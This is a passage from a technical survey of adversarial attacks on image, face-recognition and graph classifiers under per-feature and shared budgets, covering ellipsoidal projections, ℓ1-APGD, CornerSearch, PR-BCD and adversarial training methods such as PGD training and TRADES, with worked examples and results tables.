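Erdemir and colleagues step along the ordinary gradient. If the resulting perturbation δ exceeds the limit, they multiply it by ε/‖Ωδ‖ and call this a projection. Rescaling gives a permitted point, which is the nearest one under a uniform ℓ2 limit but generally not when the weights are unequal.

With Ω = diag(1, 4) and ε = 1, the perturbation (2, 1) has weighted length √(2² + 4²) ≈ 4.47. Rescaling it to weighted length 1 gives (0.447, 0.224), at a Euclidean distance of 1.74 from (2, 1). The nearest permitted point is about (0.975, 0.056), at a distance of 1.39. It keeps much more of the change to the first feature, which uses less of the limit per unit of change.

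To find the nearest point z, the attacker solves

minimise ‖z − δ‖₂² over z, subject to zᵀMz ≤ ε².

If δ lies outside the ellipsoid, z lies on its surface, and the line from z to δ meets the surface at a right angle. The direction at right angles to the surface is Mz, so δ − z = λMz for some positive number λ. When M is diagonal with entries m_i, this gives z_i = δ_i/(1 + λm_i). Putting these values into the limit leaves an equation with a single unknown:

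Σ m_iδ_i² / (1 + λm_i)² = ε².

At λ = 0, the left side exceeds ε² because δ is outside the ellipsoid. As λ grows, the left side falls steadily towards zero, so there is exactly one positive solution. In the example, the equation is 4/(1 + λ)² + 16/(1 + 16λ)² = 1, and its solution, λ ≈ 1.052, gives the point (0.975, 0.056).

The same equation arises in several other fields. *Differential Dynamic Programming for the Optimal Control Problem* (2025) calls it the secular equation and solves it with a numerically stable form of Newton's method. *Dynamical Pose Estimation* (2021), which fits geometric shapes together, proves that the solution is unique and reports that Newton's method typically finds it within 20 iterations. When M is not diagonal, the attacker can first rotate the coordinates to line up with the ellipsoid's axes, solve the same equation, and rotate back. M stays the same throughout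 an attack, so the attacker needs to compute the rotation only once. *Identification of simple reaction coordinates from complex dynamics* (2016) recommends this preparatory step when many points must be projected onto the same ellipsoid.

Rescaling δ is still sound if the attacker steps along M⁻¹g instead of the ordinary gradient g. This is equivalent to plain PGD in the units of u, which steps along Ω⁻ᵀg and then rescales u. An attacker who steps along g can use the nearest-point projection instead.

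Combining the ordinary gradient with rescaling, as Erdemir and colleagues do, can make the search converge to a suboptimal δ. Each step adds more of the gradient g, and each rescaling shrinks whatever part of δ does not point along g. If g is constant, δ ends up parallel to g, whereas at the best point on the ellipsoid Mδ is parallel to g.

In the linear example, with Ω = diag(1, 2, 4) and ε = 0.5, the mixed method converges to (−0.289, 0.144, −0.072) and leaves a margin of 0.242. More steps would not help, although the perturbation found earlier succeeds within the same limit. Erdemir and colleagues used this method to generate training examples, which may therefore have been weaker than their limits allowed. They mostly tested the trained models with attacks from other work, so the flaw does not by itself make the test results too optimistic.

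Using different shapes for the step and the projection sometimes does little harm. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (2026) computes its steps from an ellipsoid but projects onto an ℓ∞ box. Its main theorem guarantees progress only before projection. In its experiments, the projected step failed to improve the objective in a small fraction of iterations, but this had little effect on the attack's success.

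### Adding the valid range

Under a limit on correlated features, clipping one feature to its valid range can break the limit. In the two-feature example, the perturbation (1, 1) has a Mahalanobis length of 1.05. If the second feature is already at its maximum, clipping gives (1, 0), and the length rises to 1.67. The attacker should therefore clip first and rescale afterwards, as under an ordinary ℓ2 limit. Rescaling moves the input straight towards x, so the input cannot leave the valid range.

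Clipping can also turn a step that would raise the loss into one that lowers it. For the gradient (1, −0.5), Σg is (0.6, 0.3). The rise in the first feature increases the loss by more than the rise in the second reduces it. But if the first feature is already at its upper limit, clipping leaves only the rise in the second, so the loss falls. The attacker can avoid this by temporarily freezing features that the step would push out of range and recomputing the step for the others.

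With these changes, PGD for the limit ‖Ωδ‖₂ ≤ ε has six steps:

1. **Setup.** Remove permanently frozen features and compute M = ΩᵀΩ for the rest.
2. **Start.** Draw v uniformly from the ordinary ball of radius ε and set δ = Ω⁻¹v. Clip x + δ to the valid range and rescale δ if it now breaks the limit.
3. **Gradient.** Compute the gradient g of the loss at x + δ.
4. **Scaled step.** Add αM⁻¹g/√(gᵀM⁻¹g), which has a weighted length of α. Temporarily freeze any feature that is at the edge of its range and would leave it, and recompute the step.
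5. **Range and limit.** Clip x + δ to the valid range. If ‖Ωδ‖₂ still exceeds ε, multiply δ by ε/‖Ωδ‖₂.
6. **Repetition.** Repeat steps 3 to 5 and restart from new random points, keeping any perturbation that changes the prediction.

If M is diagonal, replacing step 5 with an exact projection takes little more work. The attacker clips each δ_i/(1 + λm_i) to the range available to that feature, starting with λ = 0. If the result exceeds the limit, the attacker increases λ until the weighted length equals ε.

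### An ellipsoidal attack on face recognition

Pérez, Alfarra and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Assessing and Characterizing the Semantic Robustness of Face Recognition*, used the nearest-point projection in an attack on face-recognition models. They adjusted five attributes of faces generated by the StyleGAN network (pose, age, gender, smile and eyeglasses) rather than changing pixels directly. The same numerical change affects each attribute differently, so they gave each its own limit ε_i, intended to preserve the person's identity, and set M = diag(ε₁⁻², …, ε₅⁻²). They solved the equation for λ by binary search.

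The table shows the robust accuracy of ArcFace, the most robust of the three models they tested, on 5,000 identities.

| Steps per start | 1 start | 5 starts | 20 starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.2% | 96.8% | 93.2% |
| 5 | 95.0% | 87.8% | 84.3% |
| 20 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 83.0% |

Restarts mattered far more here than in the image experiments of Mądry and colleagues, possibly because the search has only five dimensions, so a few random starts cover much more of the permitted region. Five starts of five steps each reduced robust accuracy to 87.8%, while one run of 20 steps, which took only slightly less computation, reduced it to 93.5%. Single runs may also have made slow progress because the published formula uses the raw gradient, without adjusting for its size or for the unequal limits.

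Pérez and colleagues also adapted the fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB) to look for the smallest weighted perturbation. They measured perturbations with M and gradients with M⁻¹, and changed FAB's projections to match. The attack fooled ArcFace for every identity, but the average weighted length of the perturbations ranged from 2.6 to 22.1 depending on the settings, compared with 1 at the edge of the region meant to preserve identity. With a single start, increasing iterations from 5 to 20 left the average at 7.7. They concluded that their version of FAB probably takes poor steps, so even 2.6 may be well above the true average length of the smallest perturbation.

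### What counts as an equal budget

Testing whether the shape of a limit matters requires comparing regions of similar size, which using the same ε does not achieve. Erdemir and colleagues divide their importance weights by the weights' ℓ2 norm. If all d features were equally important, every diagonal entry of Ω would be 1/√d, and ‖Ωδ‖₂ ≤ ε would allow perturbations with an ordinary ℓ2 norm of up to ε√d. For the 2,381 features in their Windows malware data, that is about 49 times ε.

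Researchers could instead match the mean limit, the ℓ2 size of the resulting perturbations or the volume of the permitted region. The next table shows how far the margin falls in the linear example under each rule, with each set of limits scaled to match a uniform limit of 0.25. The margin must fall by at least 1 for the attack to succeed.

| Shape of the limits | Equal mean limit | Equal ℓ2 size | Equal volume |
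|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| In proportion to 0.45, 0.15, 0.15 | 1.125 | 0.979 | 1.300 |
| In proportion to 0.10, 0.30, 0.35 | 0.675 | 0.620 | 0.771 |

The three shapes rank in the same order under all three rules, but the attack with the second shape succeeds under only two of them. A claim that one shape is more dangerous "at the same budget" therefore means little unless the rule is also given.

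The mean limit depends on the units of the features. Recording income in cents instead of dollars multiplies its limit by 100, and its limit then dominates the mean. Standardising the features first removes this effect, but dividing by the standard deviation and dividing by the range can give different means.

Erdemir and colleagues chose ε for each method so that the average ℓ2 size of the perturbations was about the same. This rule also depends on the units, as well as on the model and the attack. In the correlated example, the best perturbation under the same limit has an ℓ2 size of 1.34ε for the gradient (1, 1) and 0.45ε for (1, −1). The rule also counts equal changes to any two features as equally large, which is the assumption that non-uniform limits are meant to replace.

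Comparing regions by volume avoids the problem of units, because converting dollars to cents multiplies every region's volume by the same factor. *ANCER* (2021), a method for proving robustness inside ellipsoids, compares regions by a "proxy radius", the radius of a ball with the same volume. It equals r(σ₁σ₂…σ_n)^(1/n), where rσ_i is the ellipsoid's half-width along its i-th axis. In the correlated example the proxy radius is 0.77ε, so an ellipse with ε = 1.29 has the same area as a circle of radius 1. At that size, the largest gain for the gradient (1, 1) is 2.45, compared with 1.41 for the circle. However, volume gives equal weight to all directions, including those that barely affect the model. Freezing even one feature also reduces the volume to zero, however freely the others can move.

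A stricter comparison requires the perturbation to satisfy both limits. Erdemir and colleagues call this "Combo" and rescale the perturbation to meet first the limit on ‖Ωδ‖₂ and then the one on ‖δ‖₂. The second rescaling can only shrink the perturbation, so it cannot break the first limit. Every resulting attack is also a valid uniform attack, so larger changes cannot explain any difference in results. However, the uniform limit may exclude changes that the non-uniform limit was meant to allow.

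Non-uniform limits don't need to be matched to a uniform budget when they describe a known attacker. If a fraudster can misstate income by $10,000 and age by two years, adjusting those limits would make the test less realistic. When the ratios between the limits are known but their overall size is not, researchers can plot robust accuracy over a range of ε for each set of ratios.

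## Dividing one total among features with their own caps

When each feature has its own limit, the attacker can choose the change to each feature separately. An ℓ1 limit instead caps the sum of the absolute changes, so the attacker has to decide how to divide that total among the features as well as whether to increase or decrease each one.

In the linear example, the margin starts at 1 and its gradient is (2, −1, 0.5). Suppose the absolute changes can total at most 0.75.

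| How the attacker spends 0.75 | δ | Fall in the margin | Margin left |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on the first feature | (−0.75, 0, 0) | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Largest weights first, at most 0.45 per feature | (−0.45, 0.3, 0) | 1.2 | −0.2 |
| Evenly | (−0.25, 0.25, −0.25) | 0.875 | 0.125 |

The even split uses the same total but fails. The cap of 0.45 reduces the attacker's change to the weighted sum by only 0.3, because it moves 0.3 of the total from a feature with a weight of 2 to one with a weight of 1.

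### Filling the most useful features first

The second row follows a greedy rule that sorts the features from largest to smallest |g_i|, raises the first to its cap, then the next, and stops when the total runs out. This is optimal for a linear model. Suppose another division gives feature j a share while a feature i with a larger |g_i| still has room. Moving a small amount t from j to i keeps the total the same and raises the gain by t(|g_i| − |g_j|), so that division was not optimal.

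If a unit of change uses more of the total in some features than in others, the attacker sorts features by gain per unit of the total used. The greedy attack of Kireev and colleagues on fraud detectors similarly ranks changes by improvement per dollar. But the proof holds only when changes can take any size. Suppose a fraudster has $10 and three all-or-nothing options. One costs $6 and lowers the margin by 0.9, and the other two each cost $5 and lower it by 0.7. The first gives the most per dollar, but buying it leaves too little for either of the others, so the margin falls by only 0.9. Buying the other two lowers it by 1.4.

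The rule can fail for a neural network even when changes can take any size, because the network's gradient depends on what the attacker has already changed. Suppose the margin is 1 − 0.8δ₁ − 6δ₂δ₃ and the total is 1. At the original input only the first feature has a non-zero gradient, so the rule allocates the whole total to it and leaves a margin of 0.2. Allocating 0.5 to each of the other two features lowers the margin to −0.5. Recomputing the gradient during the attack would not help if the attack starts at the original input, because the gradients for the second and third features stay at zero until one of those features changes. A random start would help because it changes those features at the outset.

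A feature with a steep gradient may also lose its effect after a small change, in which case changing it all the way to its cap wastes budget. An iterative attack therefore needs a way to move budget from one feature to another, and the projection provides it.

### ℓ1-APGD

In images, the valid range caps every colour value even when nobody sets a local cap. Croce and Hein (2021) showed in *Mind the Box* that earlier ℓ1 versions of PGD left part of the budget unused because they projected onto the ℓ1 ball first and clipped to the valid range afterwards.

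Suppose the total is 1 and a step proposes changes of 1.2 and 0.8, but the first feature has room for only 0.3. Projecting onto the ℓ1 ball subtracts 0.5 from each change and gives (0.7, 0.3). Clipping then gives (0.3, 0.3), so 40% of the budget goes unused. The exact projection instead replaces each proposed change v_i with a change of size

min( max(|v_i| − λ, 0), cap_i )

in the same direction. If the clipped changes already fit the total, λ is zero. Otherwise, λ is the number that makes the sizes add up to exactly the total. Here λ = 0.1, and the result is (0.3, 0.7), which spends everything. Finding λ takes about as long as sorting the features. The formula treats each feature separately once λ is known, so it also covers local caps: cap_i is then the smaller of the local cap and the room left in the valid range.

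The valid range also changes the best step. Without it, the best ℓ1 step puts the whole budget on one feature. With it, the greedy rule applies. If colour values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a feature has room for 0.5 on average, so the usual budget of 12 fills about 24 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image. Croce and Hein judged that steps this sparse would make too little progress in 100 iterations, and designed ℓ1-APGD to begin with much broader ones:

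1. **Sparsity.** Each step changes only the features with the largest gradients, all by the same amount. At first these are a fifth of all features, or about 614 values. After every 4% of the iterations, the attack resets the number to two thirds of the features changed in the best perturbation so far.
2. **Step size.** The first steps have an ℓ1 size equal to the whole budget. If the number of features per step has fallen by 5% or less since the last check, the attack divides the step size by 1.5, down to a tenth of the budget. If the number has fallen further, the attack restores the full step size and returns to the best perturbation.
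3. **Shrinking budget.** The attack spends 30% of its iterations with three times the permitted total, 30% with twice the total and the last 40% with the real one. It projects the perturbation onto the smaller region at each change.

The third part exists because the strongest perturbations tend to lie on edges and corners of the permitted region. These points are hard to reach from inside the region, but they are in the interior of a larger ball.

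On 11 of 12 CIFAR-10 models, ℓ1-APGD left the lowest robust accuracy of eight attacks, with 100 iterations and a budget of 12. On those 11, it left accuracy 1.4 to 11.7 points lower than SLIDE, a PGD attack that changes a fixed number of features per step. On the twelfth, which had masked gradients, ℓ1-APGD left 41.4% and an ℓ1 version of the query-based Square Attack left 20.2%.

The reported ℓ1 robust accuracies of two published defences, 81.18% and 59.63%, fell to 15.1% and 7.6% respectively under an ensemble of attacks built around ℓ1-APGD. Croce and Hein had to retrain the first defence's model from its developers' code.

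### A limit on the number of pixels

The shared total can also be a count of changed pixels. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, let the attacker change at most k pixels and capped the change to each one. The cap was either the same for every pixel or set by the σ-map of local contrast. Without caps, the few altered pixels usually stand out in odd colours.

Limiting the number of changed pixels to k makes the permitted region non-convex, but the nearest permitted point is still easy to find. The attacker first clips every proposed change to its pixel's cap, then calculates how much each clipped change reduces the squared distance to the proposed image compared with leaving the pixel unchanged. The attacker keeps the k changes with the largest reductions. Suppose three grey pixels have proposed changes of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, only the first exceeds its cap,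 which is 0.05, and k is 1. Changing the first pixel by 0.05 reduces the squared distance by 0.5² − 0.45² = 0.0475, while changing the second by 0.3 reduces it by 0.3² = 0.09. The attacker therefore keeps the second change, although the first proposed change was larger.

The attack can be hard to compute even when the projection is easy. *GreedyFool* (2020) describes finding adversarial noise under an ℓ0 limit as NP-hard, meaning that no efficient exact method is known. Croce and Hein rejected repeatedly picking the most effective pixel, because it was too slow and too easily misled by a poor early choice. Their alternative, CornerSearch, uses only the model's scores. Without caps, it sets each pixel in turn to each of the eight extreme colours and ranks the results. It then combines k single-pixel changes drawn at random from the best 100, favouring those near the top, and increases k until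 the prediction changes. Each draw is independent, so a bad choice does not affect later draws. CornerSearch needed to change a median of two of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image, compared with 12 for SparseFool, an attack that uses gradients.

Caps reversed the ranking of the two search methods in the paper. On an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network with a clean accuracy of 88.4%, changing ten pixels without caps cut robust accuracy to 2.2% with CornerSearch and 7.0% with the PGD version. With σ-map caps and 100 pixels, robust accuracy was 52.4% with CornerSearch and 27.6% with the PGD version. The PGD version always changes as many pixels as it is allowed, whereas CornerSearch usually stops after a few. This difference probably matters more when changing each pixel has little effect.

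### Steering the budget with an importance map

In *Don't Waste the Noise*, released in October 2026, Shirian and Vadaei tested whether an attack does better when a map of important pixels steers its spending. A perturbation of an image with D colour values must satisfy three conditions:

x + δ in the valid range, |δ_i| ≤ E_i for every i, and (|δ₁| + … + |δ_D|)/D ≤ b.

They set b to 4/255, which gives a total of about 48 for a CIFAR-10 image, four times the usual ℓ1 budget. The caps E_i vary randomly from pixel to pixel around 12/255, with a spread parameter of 2/255. The attacker can therefore change every value by 4/255, change about a third of them by 12/255, or divide the total in some way between these two. For a linear model with equal caps and no valid-range limits, the greedy rule would change the third of the values with the largest gradients.

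A search built on sign steps tends to keep the perturbation nearly even, because each sign step moves every value by the same amount and the ℓ1 projection then subtracts the same amount from every value. Shirian and Vadaei counter this in two stages.

They build the importance map M once, from the unaltered image. For each pixel, they average the absolute gradient of the true class's score over the three colour channels. They cut off the top 0.5% of these values to remove isolated spikes, then scale the map to have a mean of 1 and keep its entries between 0.05 and 8.

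They then add a reward to the cross-entropy loss:

loss(x + δ, y) + (λ/Db) Σ (M_i − 1)|δ_i|.

The attack uses a smooth approximation to |δ_i|. Subtracting 1 centres the reward. If two pixels have entries of 1.5 and 0.5, increasing the changes to both equally does not affect the reward, but moving some of the budget from the second pixel to the first increases it. The caps and the total stay the same.

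The attack takes 50 steps with momentum and a shrinking step size. After each step, it clips to the caps, then clips to the valid range, then projects onto the ℓ1 ball. This order avoids the waste described above. In the two-feature example it gives (0.25, 0.75), which uses the whole budget but is not the nearest permitted point. Replacing these three operations with the exact projection changed success rates by at most 0.4 points.

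The comparison covered ten defended models and three baselines adapted to the same limits: Auto-PGD (APGD) with cross-entropy, APGD with the difference-of-logits ratio, and the probability margin attack. All had 50 steps and one start. The guided attack beat the best baseline on every model, by between 2.52 percentage points (from 30.83% to 33.35% on a CIFAR-100 transformer) and 17.70 points (from 37.2% to 54.9% on an ImageNet network). It put 19% to 30% of its total change into the most important tenth of the pixels, without using a larger total, while the baselines put about 11% there, close to an even spread.

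Further tests on one model per dataset separate the effect of the map from the effect of simply dividing the total unevenly among features. The table gives attack success rates.

| Version of the attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 10.2% | 23.9% | 24.0% |
| Random map | 14.2% | 28.2% | 29.2% |
| Inverted map | 14.5% | 25.9% | 23.4% |
| Importance map, not centred | 3.9% | 13.7% | 20.4% |
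| Importance map, centred | 19.6% | 37.9% | 36.8% |

A random map, which contains no information about the model, gives 31% to 43% of the full gain. On CIFAR-10, even the inverted map, which favours the least important pixels, helps as much as a random one. Part of the improvement therefore comes from making an almost even perturbation uneven, regardless of which pixels receive more of the budget. The rest depends on the map favouring the right pixels. Without centring, the reward encourages larger changes everywhere, and the attack does worse than with no map.

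Concentrating more of the budget on important pixels can lower the success rate. On CIFAR-10, success peaked at 20.6% with λ = 0.35 and fell to 14.7% with λ = 1, while the share of the budget on those pixels kept rising. The importance map also helped on all three datasets when the attack used three other losses in place of cross-entropy, so its benefit does not depend on cross-entropy.

The main weakness is the choice of baselines, because APGD and the probability margin attack, in the forms used here, were not designed for a shared total. In a separate reference comparison, Shirian and Vadaei included ℓ1-APGD, which was designed for a shared total, and the fast minimum-norm attack (FMN), adapting both to the same caps and total. They report that ℓ1-APGD remained stronger.

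| Model | Guided attack | Adapted FMN | Adapted ℓ1-APGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16, CIFAR-10 | 17.98% | 22.88% | 32.55% |
| WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-100 | 32.53% | 43.23% | 49.19% |
| Swin-L, ImageNet | 36.00% | 16.50% | 69.00% |

ℓ1-APGD is the better choice for testing a defence under these limits, since the guided attack would miss many of the adversarial examples that ℓ1-APGD finds. ℓ1-APGD already ranks features by their current gradient at every step, so it may have less to gain from a fixed map, but whether adding one would help is an open question.

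The experiments also provide little evidence about unequal caps. In controls on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, giving every pixel a cap of 12/255 produced the same success rates as the varied caps, 19.6% and 36.8% respectively. This is unsurprising, because most of the varied caps were within a few 255ths of one another and they did not depend on the image or the model. Removing the caps raised success to 40.4% on ImageNet but lowered it to 18.3% on CIFAR-10. The fall on CIFAR-10 is due to the search, since every perturbation allowed with caps is also allowed without them.

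The guided perturbations are easier to see by the usual measures. On ImageNet, their average perceptual distance (LPIPS) was 0.051, against about 0.042 for the baselines, and their largest change to a single value averaged 16.9/255, against 11.5/255 to 13.7/255 for the baselines. An attacker who needs to avoid being noticed by a person would have to weigh this against the higher success rate.

### Changing the edges of a graph

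Attacks on graphs have the same kind of budget, with more complicated caps. A graph neural network might classify each paper in a citation network using its words and those of the papers linked to it. The attacker adds or deletes links, called edges. A shared budget limits the number of edge changes in the whole graph, and a local cap limits the number at each node.

The first difficulty is size. PubMed, a citation graph with 19,717 nodes, has about 194 million pairs of nodes, and each is a possible change. Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*, avoid storing them all. Their attack, projected randomised block coordinate descent (PR-BCD), works as follows:

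1. **Block.** Draw a random set of node pairs and give each a number between 0 and 1, the probability of changing that edge. All other pairs stay as they are.
2. **Gradient step.** Adjust these probabilities to raise the loss.
3. **Projection.** If they add up to more than the budget, subtract the same amount from each and clip to between 0 and 1, so that the total fits. This is the ℓ1 projection with a cap of 1 on every pair.
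4. **Replacement.** Keep the promising pairs, replace those that have fallen to zero with new random ones, and repeat. If too few have, replace the lowest half.
5. **Final choice.** Stop replacing pairs, refine the probabilities, and use them to draw actual edge changes within the budget.

Memory use grows with the size of the block instead of the number of pairs. Geisler and colleagues attacked all 2.5 million nodes of a graph at once.

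Because all the nodes share one budget, the loss also determines which nodes get attacked. Cross-entropy keeps rising as a wrong prediction gets worse, and on PubMed the attack used much of its budget on nodes the network already misclassified. If the attack ignores misclassified nodes, the score margin still weights progress on all the others equally, so the attack may use its edges on confident predictions without changing any of them. Geisler and colleagues use tanh(−margin), which is steepest at the decision boundary and nearly flat far from it on either side. Changing the loss in this way could double an attack's strength.

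PR-BCD has no cap per node. Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023) point out in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* that a 5% budget on the Cora-ML citation graph permits 798 changes, although most nodes have fewer than three edges. The attacker can replace a node's entire neighbourhood, after which its original label may no longer be right. To prevent this, the paper limits the changes at each node to half its number of edges, rounded down (a quarter on the large arXiv graph). Under the one-half rule, a node with a single edge has a cap of zero.

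These caps overlap because an edge counts against the nodes at both ends, which makes exact projection hard. The capped attack, LR-BCD, instead uses the greedy rule, which goes through the proposed changes from the largest value to the smallest and accepts each one if the total and both nodes have budget left. With overlapping caps, this rule is no longer optimal, even for a linear objective. For example, if four nodes in a chain, A–B–C–D, are each allowed one change, and changing A–B is worth 0.8, B–C 0.9 and C–D 0.8, the greedy rule picks B–C. This blocks the other two changes, which together are worth 1.6.

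The table shows the accuracy of a standard graph convolutional network under both attacks. The percentages in the headings give the total budget as a share of the edges at the attacked nodes.

| Graph | No attack | 10%, no node caps | 10%, node caps | 25%, no node caps | 25%, node caps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 82.5% | 57.4% | 59.2% | 38.0% | 48.5% |
| CiteSeer | 72.0% | 51.7% | 54.7% | 38.0% | 45.3% |
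| PubMed | 77.4% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 39.3% | 52.8% |

The caps matter more as the total grows, since a small total allows less rewiring of whole neighbourhoods. Part of the difference may arise because the greedy projection misses better choices, so the capped figures could overstate robustness more than the uncapped ones.

*Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (Ngo, Alom and colleagues, May 2026) gives the attacker a separate budget of one to five edge changes for each target node, with no further caps. It reports more than 453,000 experiments with seven attacks, all computed on substitute networks. On graphs where linked nodes tend to share a class, PR-BCD was the strongest attack in 4 of 12 settings with one change, while an older attack called Nettack was strongest in 36 of 48 settings with two to five changes. On graphs where linked nodes tend to differ, the ranking was completely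 different. With one change on the Squirrel graph, PR-BCD fooled a standard network on 69.9% of targets and Nettack on 1.9%.

A naive baseline that chose edges using node degrees and features, without gradients, was the strongest attack in 19 of 45 tests against defended networks on the first kind of graph. The optimised attacks were computed without knowledge of the defences, so this result is better evidence that they transfer poorly than that optimisation has little value.

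The number of edges at the target strongly affected the attacks' success. Even without a defence, the attacks fooled the networks on only 5% to 28% of the best-connected targets when the networks were retrained on the altered graph. Ngo and colleagues argue that the usual choice of targets under-represents such nodes and so makes attacks look stronger than they are. The form of the budget also contributes to the difference between nodes, because five changes can replace the whole neighbourhood of a node with five edges but barely alter that of a node with 200. Caps in proportion to the number of edges, like those of Gosch and colleagues, would allow the first node only two changes and the second up to 100.

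## Training on attacks under a uniform limit

Ordinary training looks for weights that give a low loss on the training examples as they stand. Adversarial training looks for weights that give a low loss after an attacker has altered every example as harmfully as the budget allows. With θ for the weights, the problem is

minimise over θ the average of [ maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(x + δ, y; θ) ].

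The inner maximisation is the fixed-budget attack, and the outer minimisation is training. Mądry and colleagues made this min-max problem the standard formulation in 2017 and pointed out that a small enough loss throughout the permitted region guarantees that it contains no adversarial example. A worst-case cross-entropy below log 2, about 0.693, is enough, because the true class then has a probability above 1/2 at every permitted point.

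Nobody can solve either half exactly for a neural network, so training alternates between them:

1. Draw a batch of training examples.
2. Attack each example using the current weights, usually with about ten steps of projected gradient descent (PGD) from a random start.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss at x + δ with respect to the weights, treating δ as fixed.
4. Move the weights a small step against this gradient.
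5. Repeat with the next batch. Every so often, attack a held-out set of examples and save the weights if their robust accuracy is the best so far.

### What the attack does to a linear model

For two classes, cross-entropy is the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−margin)). In the linear example the margin is 1, so the loss is 0.313. The best ℓ∞ attack with ε = 0.25 lowers the margin to 0.125 and raises the loss to 0.633. For any weights w, the worst-case loss is

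log( 1 + exp( −margin + ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + |w₃|) ) ).

The attack therefore acts as a penalty on the size of the weights. Training can lower this loss by raising the margin or by shrinking the weights, and putting weight on a feature lowers the loss only if the feature adds more to the margin than the attacker can remove.

An ordinary weight penalty pulls every weight towards zero with the same strength, whatever the model predicts. Here the strength is ε times the probability that the model assigns to the wrong class on the attacked input, which is 0.25 × 0.469, or 0.117, in the example. With the same weights and a margin of 10, it would be about 0.00003, so training barely changes the weights once the model classifies an attacked input correctly with high confidence.

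### Danskin's theorem

Step 3 treats δ as fixed, although the best perturbation depends on the weights. A theorem that Danskin published in 1967 justifies this. If a single perturbation δ* attains the maximum, and the loss is smooth in the weights, then

∇_θ [ max over δ of loss(x + δ, y; θ) ] = ∇_θ loss(x + δ*, y; θ).

A small change in the weights may shift δ*, but because δ* maximises the loss within the limit, the shift has no first-order effect on the loss. In the linear example, δ* = (−0.25, 0.25, −0.25) stays the same until a weight changes sign.

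The theorem gives a weaker guarantee when several perturbations tie for the maximum. Mądry and colleagues inferred that a step against the gradient at any one of them would still lower the worst-case loss. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) gave a counterexample in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*. To illustrate the problem, suppose a model has two weights and the gradients at two tied perturbations are (2, 1) and (−2, 1). A step along (−2, −1) lowers the loss at the first perturbation at a rate of 5 but raises it at the second at a rate of 3, so the worst-case loss rises. A step along (0, −1) lowers both losses. The original proof had shown only that moving along the gradient raises the worst-case loss, which does not imply that moving the opposite way lowers it.

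The practical harm seems small. Latorre and colleagues derived a better direction from the theorem, and on CIFAR-10 it raised robustness faster early in training. But ordinary PGD training gave better results on networks with ReLU units and batch normalisation, a common combination in image classifiers. They write that current theory cannot explain why.

Even with perfect attacks, the alternation may not converge. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) proves this for a linear classifier when each side in turn plays its best response to the other. Suppose a weak feature averages 0.1 in one class and −0.1 in the other, and ε is 0.25. If the feature's weight is positive, the attacker shifts the averages to −0.15 and 0.15, and a classifier retrained on those examples gives the feature a negative weight. The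 attacker then shifts the averages to 0.35 and −0.35, and the weight becomes positive again. A weight of zero would end the cycle. The paper proves that its game has a unique, robust equilibrium, but best responses need not reach it. Small weight steps should dampen such swings, although the paper also reports non-convergence in experiments.

### When the inner attack is poor

A weak attack harms training more than any of these subtleties. Suppose the attacker in the linear example gets one sign wrong and uses (−0.25, −0.25, −0.25). The margin is then 0.625 and the loss 0.429, well below the loss of 0.633 under the correct attack. Training on the correct attack would move the second weight, −1, towards zero, but training on this one moves it further away, which makes the correct attack even stronger.

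Training minimises the worst-case loss only if the attacks are exact. Poor attacks give only a lower bound on that loss, so a low training loss does not guarantee that the worst-case loss is low. Liang and colleagues warn that a substantially suboptimal δ can give a misleading weight update, but note that practitioners generally stop the attack early anyway. Mądry and colleagues partly answered this concern by observing that a local maximum is the true maximum of some smaller region around it, so the update should at least lower the loss at the adversarial example that the attack found. The loss may not fall elsewhere in the permitted region.

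### The first robust CIFAR-10 networks

Mądry and colleagues trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8/255, using seven PGD steps of 2/255. They did not restart the attack, because each pass through the data gives every image a new random start. The table compares three ways of training the same network.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Under the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) | Under 20-step PGD |
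|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| On FGSM examples | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| On PGD examples | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

PGD training made the network far more robust but lowered its clean accuracy by about eight points. Network size also affected the results. A version a tenth as wide reached 79.4% clean and 43.7% robust accuracy. On handwritten digits, the smallest networks were accurate after ordinary training, but after PGD training they gave every image the same label. A boundary that stays some distance from every training example has to be more complicated than one that only separates the classes, and a small network may be unable to represent it.

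### TRADES: setting a price on robustness

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) splits the robust error into the share of inputs that the model misclassifies without any attack and the share that are classified correctly but lie within ε of the decision boundary.

They built a small example in which the two parts conflict completely. The inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, divided into bands of width ε that alternate between two classes. The perfect classifier makes no mistakes on unaltered inputs, but every input lies within ε of the next band, so an attacker can always fool it. A classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong on half the inputs, but attacks can't increase its error rate.

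Their method, TRADES, gives each part its own term:

minimise over θ the average of [ loss(x, y) + β · maximum over δ of D(p(x), p(x + δ)) ].

Here p(x) is the model's list of class probabilities, and D measures how far two such lists differ. D is usually the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the lists are equal and about 0.23 when an attack moves a two-class prediction from 90/10 to 60/40. The first term rewards accuracy on unaltered images, and the second rewards predictions that change little under attack, whether or not they are correct.

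The inner attack must start slightly away from x, because D is at its minimum there and its gradient is zero. Zhang and colleagues add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 and then run PGD as usual.

Raising β buys robustness with clean accuracy. These are their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with a limit of 0.031 (just under 8/255) and a 20-step PGD attack:

| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
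|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% |
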